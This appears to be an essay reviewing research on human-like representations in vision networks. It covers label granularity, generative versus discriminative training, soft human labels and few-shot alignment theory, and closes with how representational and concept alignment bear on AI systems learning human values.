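A network can sort pictures into eight broad classes without learning to tell a beagle from a basset hound. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that fine-grained recognition requires more than a handful of broad distinctions. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020), a network trained on 11 broad ImageNet classes was worse at finding pictures of the same fine class than one trained without labels to tell every picture apart. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than either alone. The share of pictures whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same fine class rose to 51.4%, from 42.8% without the broad labels.

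Networks can even learn broad classes better from fine labels than from broad ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), networks trained on fine labels with 40% of the pictures recognised broad classes more accurately than networks trained on broad labels with all of them. This held for CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) found that the better choice depends on scale. Fine labels gave higher accuracy with few pictures or a large network, and broad labels did with many pictures or a small network. By contrast, broad labels worked well with very few pictures in Mehta and Bonner's experiment, which measured similarity to people rather than accuracy. The labels that make a network most accurate may therefore not be those that make it most human-like.

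Mehta and Bonner suggest that a network could learn broad classes first and fine ones later. Two earlier studies disagree about how well this works. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 308 everyday names, so that all breeds of dog became "dog". A network trained on these names explained 57% of the variance in people's similarity ratings, compared with 38% for one trained on the original labels. It also separated natural from artificial things, although the labels didn't mark that distinction. But a network that learned the everyday names first and the original labels afterwards explained only 41%, while one trained in the opposite order explained 57%.

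Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, used 30 everyday categories, such as lion and banana, and ten broader ones, such as mammal and fruit. When every object in an odd-one-out triplet came from a different broad category, a network trained only on the broad labels matched 63% of human choices. One trained only on the everyday labels matched 59%. On fMRI recordings from three people, however, the order was reversed:

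| Training labels | Correlation with brain recordings |
|---|---|
| Broad only | 0.422 |
| Everyday only | 0.496 |
| Everyday, then broad | 0.503 |
| Broad, then everyday | 0.538 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. That difference is still a reason not to choose labels based on similarity judgements alone.

Ahn and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that meaningless broad groups can help. They grouped unrelated categories, such as flute, lemon and lion, and trained a network first on these groups and then on the everyday labels. It sometimes did about as well as one that had started with sensible groups. Pixel-based classes failed in Mehta and Bonner's experiment, perhaps because a network can sort pictures by brightness without recognising anything in them. A network has to learn to recognise flutes, lemons and lions to put them in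 one group. Yang and colleagues' networks also kept airplanes and dogs apart inside a merged class.

### Between naming pictures and modelling them

The number of classes is one way to vary the objective while keeping the network and the pictures fixed. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied something else. A classifier is a discriminative model, which learns the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $\mathbf{x}$. A generative model learns how probable the picture itself is. The two fit together in one formula:

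$$\log p(\mathbf{x},y) = \log p(y\mid\mathbf{x}) + \log p(\mathbf{x}).$$

A joint energy-based model, or JEM, learns both parts with one ordinary classifier. Adding 3 to every logit does not change the label probabilities, so cross-entropy leaves the overall level of the logits free. A JEM uses this level to represent how plausible the picture is, by making $p(\mathbf{x})$ proportional to $\sum_j e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the logit of class $j$. Adding 3 to every logit then makes the picture about 20 times as probable. Training for this part alters images in small, slightly random steps until their plausibility under the model rises. It then lowers the plausibility of these artificial images and raises that of real ones.

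Chang Ortega and colleagues weighted the generative part by $\alpha$ and the discriminative part by $1-\alpha$, and rescaled the generative part so that both had a comparable effect on the parameters. They trained networks at 11 settings of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and compared them with people on six tests. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at 0.3. Networks trained at 0.8 best matched how people's answers spread over several labels when a picture is ambiguous. Most of the other tests had their best setting around 0.5 or 0.6, and no test had its best setting at 0 or 1.

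An intermediate setting did best in all six tests, but this is weaker evidence for a balance than it seems. Nine of the 11 settings are intermediate, so if the best setting in each test were random, all six would be intermediate about 30% of the time. The purely generative network also never learned any labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests that require them. Shape bias, for instance, rose steadily with $\alpha$ up to the last setting at which it could be measured reliably, which suggests that more generative training increases shape bias, not that a balance is best.

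Judgements of gloss (how shiny a surface looks) give better evidence because the researchers could compare all the networks using their internal representations. An earlier study found that a generative network predicted these judgements better than a classifier, but the two networks had different designs. Among the JEMs, the purely discriminative network beat the purely generative one, and an even mixture beat both of them as well as the two networks from the earlier study.

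Scale still mattered on at least one of the six tests. The large image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion made mistakes more like people's than any JEM did, though they were also trained on more varied pictures and on text.

Both experiments suggest that ordinary 1,000-way classification isn't the best objective for human-like vision, but they change it in opposite directions, since broad labels let a network ignore detail and generative training makes it capture detail. The JEM tests don't include the THINGS judgements, so they can't show which change would help more on those judgements. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest, after seeing their results, that generative training helps more when a task depends on the details of the image than when it depends on categories. If so, it should do little for the broad groupings that eight-class training improves. They also cite a 2024 study by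 Lorenz Linhardt and colleagues, in which image generators picked the odd one out no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

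## When human-like representations help a model generalise

A network trained on eight broad classes can match people's similarity judgements and still be useless for telling a beagle from a basset hound, so agreement with people does not by itself make a model useful in practice. The usual argument for seeking agreement is that people learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar conditions, so a network that represents things as they do should generalise better. But in their 2025 survey of the field, Muttenthaler and colleagues still list as an open problem whether more human-like representations lead to more human-like behaviour.

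### Fifty opinions about one small picture

CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, small enough that people sometimes disagree about what they show. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, used this disagreement as training data. They asked 2,571 online workers to sort pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and collected 511,400 answers, about 51 for each of the 10,000 pictures in the test set. A picture's *soft label* gives each class the share of people who chose it, while an ordinary, or hard, label gives all the probability to one class.

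If $h_c$ is the share of people who chose class $c$ and $p_c$ is the network's probability for it, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c h_c \log p_c .$$

With a hard label, one $h_c$ is 1 and the rest are 0, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose 70% of people call a blurry animal a cat, 30% call it a dog and nobody calls it a truck. Three networks might respond like this:

| Cat, dog, truck | Loss with the hard label "cat" | Loss with the soft label |
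|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.70, 0.01, 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.63 |

With the hard label, the overconfident first network has the lowest loss, and the other two have the same loss. With the soft label, the second network has the lowest loss because its uncertainty matches people's. Its loss is close to the minimum of 0.61, which a network reaches by assigning 70% to cat and 30% to dog.

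Soft labels also weaken the pressure that pushed the wolf away from the dog in the first section. The slope of the loss with respect to the "dog" logit is $p_{\text{dog}} - h_{\text{dog}}$. Under the hard label, $h_{\text{dog}}$ is 0, so training keeps lowering the dog's score while $p_{\text{dog}}$ is above zero, whereas under the soft label $h_{\text{dog}}$ is 0.3 and the pressure stops when $p_{\text{dog}}$ falls to 30%. Nothing changes for a picture that everyone calls a cat, and about 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the human uncertainty.

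Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional designs on 9,000 of the pictures at a time, once with each kind of label. They then tested them on collections that differed more and more from the training pictures. In the most distant one, ImageNet-Far, an ibex counts as a deer and a zebra as a horse. These are the averages for the nearest and the most distant collection:

| Test pictures | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, hard labels | Loss, soft labels |
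|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy improved for every network design on every test collection, though the gains were small. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that the gain in percentage points grows as the test pictures become less familiar, but soft labels removed about 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and only 4% of those on ImageNet-Far. The loss improved more than the accuracy did, mainly because the networks became much less confident when they were wrong.

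To check whether any soft label would have done as well, the researchers took networks already trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and trained them further with several kinds of label. One alternative, mixup, blends two pictures and their labels and uses no human uncertainty. Another gives every cat picture the same soft label, the average of people's answers to all the cat pictures. A third shows the network one human answer at a time, drawn at random. The table gives the loss for two of the eight designs, PyramidNet and a variant of ResNet called ResNet preact, first against people's answers and then against the ordinary labels of 2,000 newly collected pictures.

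| Further training | ResNet preact, people | ResNet preact, new pictures | PyramidNet, people | PyramidNet, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Hard labels | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| One soft label per class | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| One soft label per picture | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| One random human answer at a time | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

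Labels for individual pictures were best at predicting how people disagree, but their advantage on new pictures is less clear. In both of these designs, ten class averages did slightly better than a separate soft label for each picture, and in ResNet preact so did mixup. In several other designs, including VGG and DenseNet, the separate labels did slightly better than the averages. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which classes people tend to confuse, which requires far less information from people than half a million answers. Drawing one of a picture's answers at random each time it came up in training made better use of the same data, perhaps because the extra variation makes a network less likely to memorise its training pictures.

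The results for adversarial attacks are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The simpler attack makes one small change to every pixel, in the direction that raises the loss. Under this attack, networks trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on hard labels in five of the eight designs, less accurate in two and equal in one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. The stronger attack repeats such steps, and it reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose much more slowly with human labels, and Peterson and colleagues take this to mean that such networks require more effort to attack. But lower confidence alone can produce a lower loss. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9, and one that assigns it 13% has a loss of 2.0, though both may give the wrong answer.

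Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't obviously scale. At 51 answers per picture, ImageNet would need about 65 million answers. AligNet avoids collecting that many by having a teacher network estimate how people's answers would split, although most of its one-shot gains came from the rest of the training procedure.

### Why very low agreement might help too

Human labels make a network more human-like and slightly more accurate, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* that becoming more human-like doesn't always help. On their account, a network learns well from a few examples when it agrees with people either very often or very rarely, and learns worst in between.

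In their argument, a teacher sees a new object, such as a fox, and a student doesn't. The teacher can describe it only by comparing it with objects they both know, as in "the fox is closer to the dog than to the teapot". Each comparison carries one bit of information. If the teacher and student have identical representations, the number of comparisons the student needs grows with $d\log n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of known objects.

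Now suppose the student disagrees with the teacher about a share $\varepsilon$ of all comparisons. The teacher's answers then resemble messages over a faulty line that flips that share of the bits. Information theory gives the amount that each answer still conveys:

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon) .$$

The student needs $1/C$ times as many answers as before.

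| Agreement | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student who disagrees with the teacher nine times out of ten can reverse every answer the teacher gives and be right nine times out of ten. A student who disagrees half the time learns nothing from the answers. Class labels can be translated into comparisons of this kind, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect the same U-shape when a network learns new classes from a few labelled pictures.

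They tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. The models had to learn the classes of CIFAR-100 from between one and 80 examples each. Those that agreed most with people did best, and those that agreed least did better than those in the middle. The same order appeared on pictures chosen or made to be difficult. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for groups of five models, ranked by how well their similarities correlated with people's:

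| Agreement with people | Photographs that fool most models | Paintings, toys and statues | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9 | 61.6 | 48.1 |
| Average | 10.3 | 39.2 | 26.9 |
| Lowest | 30.9 | 51.3 | 38.1 |

These large gaps may partly reflect differences in ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which correlates with accuracy on the three collections at 0.81 to 0.86. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for this in an analysis of all 491 models. They replaced each model's agreement score with its squared distance from the average, so models equally far above and below the average get the same value. This value correlated with accuracy on the difficult pictures at only 0.15 to 0.24. The relation with learning from few examples was stronger, and agreement accounted for about 20% of the differences in one-shot accuracy.

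The good performance of the least human-like models may have little to do with the theory. A network whose representations held no information about likeness would agree with people about half the time. To fall far below that, it would have to be systematically wrong, placing the dog nearer to the teapot than to the wolf and making similar errors in most other comparisons. Training on photographs seems unlikely to produce such errors. The collection also contains four versions of the transformer BEiT, which all agree very little with people and learn well from few examples. They could make up most of the lowest group of five. More likely, BEiT's representations contain the right information in a form that raw distances don't reveal, as CLIP's did in the odd-one-out test. The classifier that learns the new classes can reweight a representation, whereas the student in the theory can't.

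The theory also treats disagreements as random flips, so only their number matters. The gLocal experiments suggest that where they occur matters a great deal. An unrestricted linear map brought CLIP about as close to people on THINGS as gLocal did, but it made CLIP much worse at learning new classes because it scrambled the differences between similar things.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a related limit. Agreement with people, which they measured on colour photographs, predicted learning best on CIFAR-100, less well on grey pictures of clothing and least well on handwritten digits. They also point out that human perception may be the wrong standard in fields such as protein folding, where a model should agree with the laws of physics instead. They conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The gLocal comparison casts doubt on whether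 it is often sufficient, at least when agreement is measured by a single number.

Scale had mixed effects in this collection. Deeper ResNets agreed better with people but learned no better from few examples. In a later version of the same design, greater depth had the opposite effect, while larger Swin transformers did better on both measures. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K also tended to improve both, a more consistent effect than that of model size.

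### Pose, layout and the number of things

If it matters where a model agrees with people, researchers should choose the judgements they train on with a purpose in mind. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) chose what they call mid-level similarity, which lies between pixel colours and the names of objects. It includes object pose, camera perspective, foreground colour and the number of items. They used image generators to make pictures that vary in these respects, and asked people which of two pictures was more like a reference picture.

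The triplets in THINGS leave much room for opinion, whereas *DreamSim* relies on judgements that are nearly automatic and shared by all observers. One would therefore expect *DreamSim* to need fewer triplets. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), which uses *DreamSim* to measure how original generated pictures are, puts the number at around 20,000, compared with millions for THINGS.

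DreamSim combines the representations of several pretrained models and measures the distance between two pictures as one minus their cosine similarity. Suppose a reference picture shows two ducks swimming to the left. Picture A shows two geese in the same position and has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the reference, so its distance is 0.20. Picture B shows five ducks on a lawn and has a similarity of 0.85, so its distance is 0.15. If people choose A as more similar to the reference, the metric ranks the two pictures in the wrong order, and training must bring A closer to the reference or move B away.

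This makes a better measure of similarity, but the representation may not be better for anything else. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, tested this by training models such as CLIP and DINO further on perceptual judgements and then trying them on other tasks. They say the original models capture many properties of a picture but give them the wrong weights, as the linear probe suggested. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), the adjusted models did better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same particular object, and segmentation (outlining each thing in a scene). Sundaram and colleagues also tested depth estimation, and report improvements over the original models on many tasks.

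The tasks that benefited depend on properties that varied in the pictures people compared. The pictures differed in the number of items, and the models improved at counting. The pictures also differed in pose, which matters when a system has to find a particular mug seen from another side, and in layout, which matters for segmentation. This overlap may explain why the method worked, but confirming that would require a comparison with models trained in the same way on other kinds of judgement.

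If this explanation is right, the same training should help little on a task that depends on something else, and could do harm. The clearest harm came from fitting the unrestricted map to a different kind of judgement, the THINGS triplets. Two tasks may also need opposite adjustments. A program that looks for a mug in a photo library should ignore which way the handle points, but a robot that has to pick the mug up needs that information. A single distance between two pictures can't suit both tasks. DreamSim showed this limit when people judged one named aspect at a time.

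Later work has looked for benefits beyond the usual tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* reports that using such models improves predictions, from brain activity, of which picture a person is looking at. This is encouraging, but the task favours human-aligned models, since the decoded signal comes from a human visual system.

Making a model easier for people to understand is a separate goal from helping it generalise, and different human judgements seem to be useful for it. In the six models that Colin and colleagues tested, ease of understanding correlated with agreement with people about broad categories, but not with agreement about fine visual detail or with performance on any of the benchmarks they examined. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) likewise reports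 that label-trained models are easier to understand than newer ones. Judgements like those in THINGS might therefore suit a model that doctors need to check, while judgements like DreamSim's might suit one that counts cells. Six models are weak evidence for this advice, however, and it is not yet known whether training on broad judgements makes a given model easier to understand.

### Learning what people value

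An assistant that learns someone's preferences also has to generalise from few examples, and its mistakes can hurt people while it learns. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) describes a robot that steals some sweets and is told off. The robot should conclude, without trying it, that stealing a purse is also wrong.

Whether a robot generalises from one example as a person would depends on which actions it treats as similar. Suppose it learns that stealing sweets has a score of −2, and predicts the score of any new action by multiplying −2 by that action's similarity to the theft. A person might give stealing a purse a similarity of 0.8 and buying sweets a similarity of 0.2, giving predictions of −1.6 and −0.4. A robot that pays more attention to the sweets than to the stealing might reverse the two similarities, and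 so steal the purse rather than buy the sweets.

Wynn and colleagues used a standard method of this kind, Gaussian process regression, which also takes into account how similar the known actions are to one another. In the simplest case there are two known actions with scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ and a similarity of $c_p$ to each other, and a new action with a similarity of $c_g$ to both. If every action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the prediction is

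$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{1+c_p} .$$

With two scores of −2, $c_g = 0.6$ and $c_p = 0.5$, the prediction is −1.6. A learner that underestimates $c_g$ by 0.2 predicts −1.07, an error of 0.53. One that overestimates $c_p$ by 0.2 predicts −1.41, an error of 0.19. In this example, judging how a new situation resembles familiar ones matters more than judging how the familiar ones relate to each other.

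The formula measures how far the learner departs from what a person's own similarity judgements would predict. Those judgements may not predict the person's values. Someone may find two actions very alike, such as lying to a surprise party's guest of honour and lying to a customer, yet think one is much worse than the other.

In their experiments, Wynn and colleagues collected value judgements and similarity judgements from people about short written descriptions of actions. They also collected similarity judgements from several language models. Each simulated agent received one fixed table of similarities and had to learn the values from feedback:

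1. The agent sees ten actions, drawn at random from a set of 50.
2. For each action, it draws one plausible score from its current estimates, and it takes the action with the highest. Actions it is unsure about therefore get an occasional trial.
3. It receives the human score for that action, with some random noise, and updates its estimates.
4. If the human score is below 50, the action counts as harmful.
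5. The agent repeats this 1,000 times.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents whose tables of similarities were closer to people's learned faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. These agents also did better with actions they hadn't met during learning. The researchers found this pattern first for morality and then for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. The agents learn in the same way and differ only in their tables, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing ready-made vision models. A table from a better language model could still help for reasons other than its likeness to the human one, such as being less noisy.

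The theory behind this experiment contradicts the U-shape, although Sucholutsky and Griffiths worked on both. In this theory, error keeps growing as agreement falls, even when agreement is already very low. The two differ because the student in the earlier argument can work out that it should reverse the teacher's answers, while the agent, whose similarities are fixed, can't. Which theory applies to a real network probably depends on how much of its representation can change during learning.

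The agent in the experiment picks from 50 written descriptions, but a deployed assistant composes its own actions. The consequences of those actions may appear only after many steps, and few users would score a thousand of the assistant's choices. The agent's reward is also the human score itself, so the results show how quickly a system can learn what people value, not whether it would act on what it learned. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient. Reducing harmful actions also doesn't eliminate them, and even one may be too many if the harm is serious.

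### Concepts before values

Some of the same researchers make a stronger claim in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). They argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so an AI system has to share those concepts before it can share the values.

Rane and colleagues analyse how differences in concepts affect inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what they do. Imagine a woman who takes ten minutes to walk around a frozen pond that she could have crossed in two. She thinks of the pond as water, so crossing it never occurs to her. A robot that represents the ice as a path assumes that she saw the short cut and rejected it. It may conclude that she enjoys long walks, and plan longer ones for her. More observations of the same kind would only strengthen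 the mistake, because she would walk around the pond every time. Rane and colleagues show formally that ignoring differences in concepts can lead to such systematic errors. They propose inferring the person's concepts and values together, so that the robot also considers that she may not have thought of the ice as a path.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) extend the argument with ideas from philosophy and cognitive science, and propose using existing tools from cognitive science and AI research to align the concepts of people and machines. Similarity judgements are an obvious but limited candidate, because they can show that people consider a pond similar to a lake without showing whether anyone thinks of walking on it.

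How strictly an agent needs to share people's concepts depends on what it lacks. If it weighs similarities differently from people, enough feedback on each action will correct it, though shared concepts make learning faster and less harmful. If its representation gives two actions the same vector, no amount of feedback can teach it to value them differently. In the third case, the pond example, the robot can represent everything the woman does and still misread her because it has no model of how she sees the scene. Training a network's similarities to match people's would help most with the first problem and might not help with the last.
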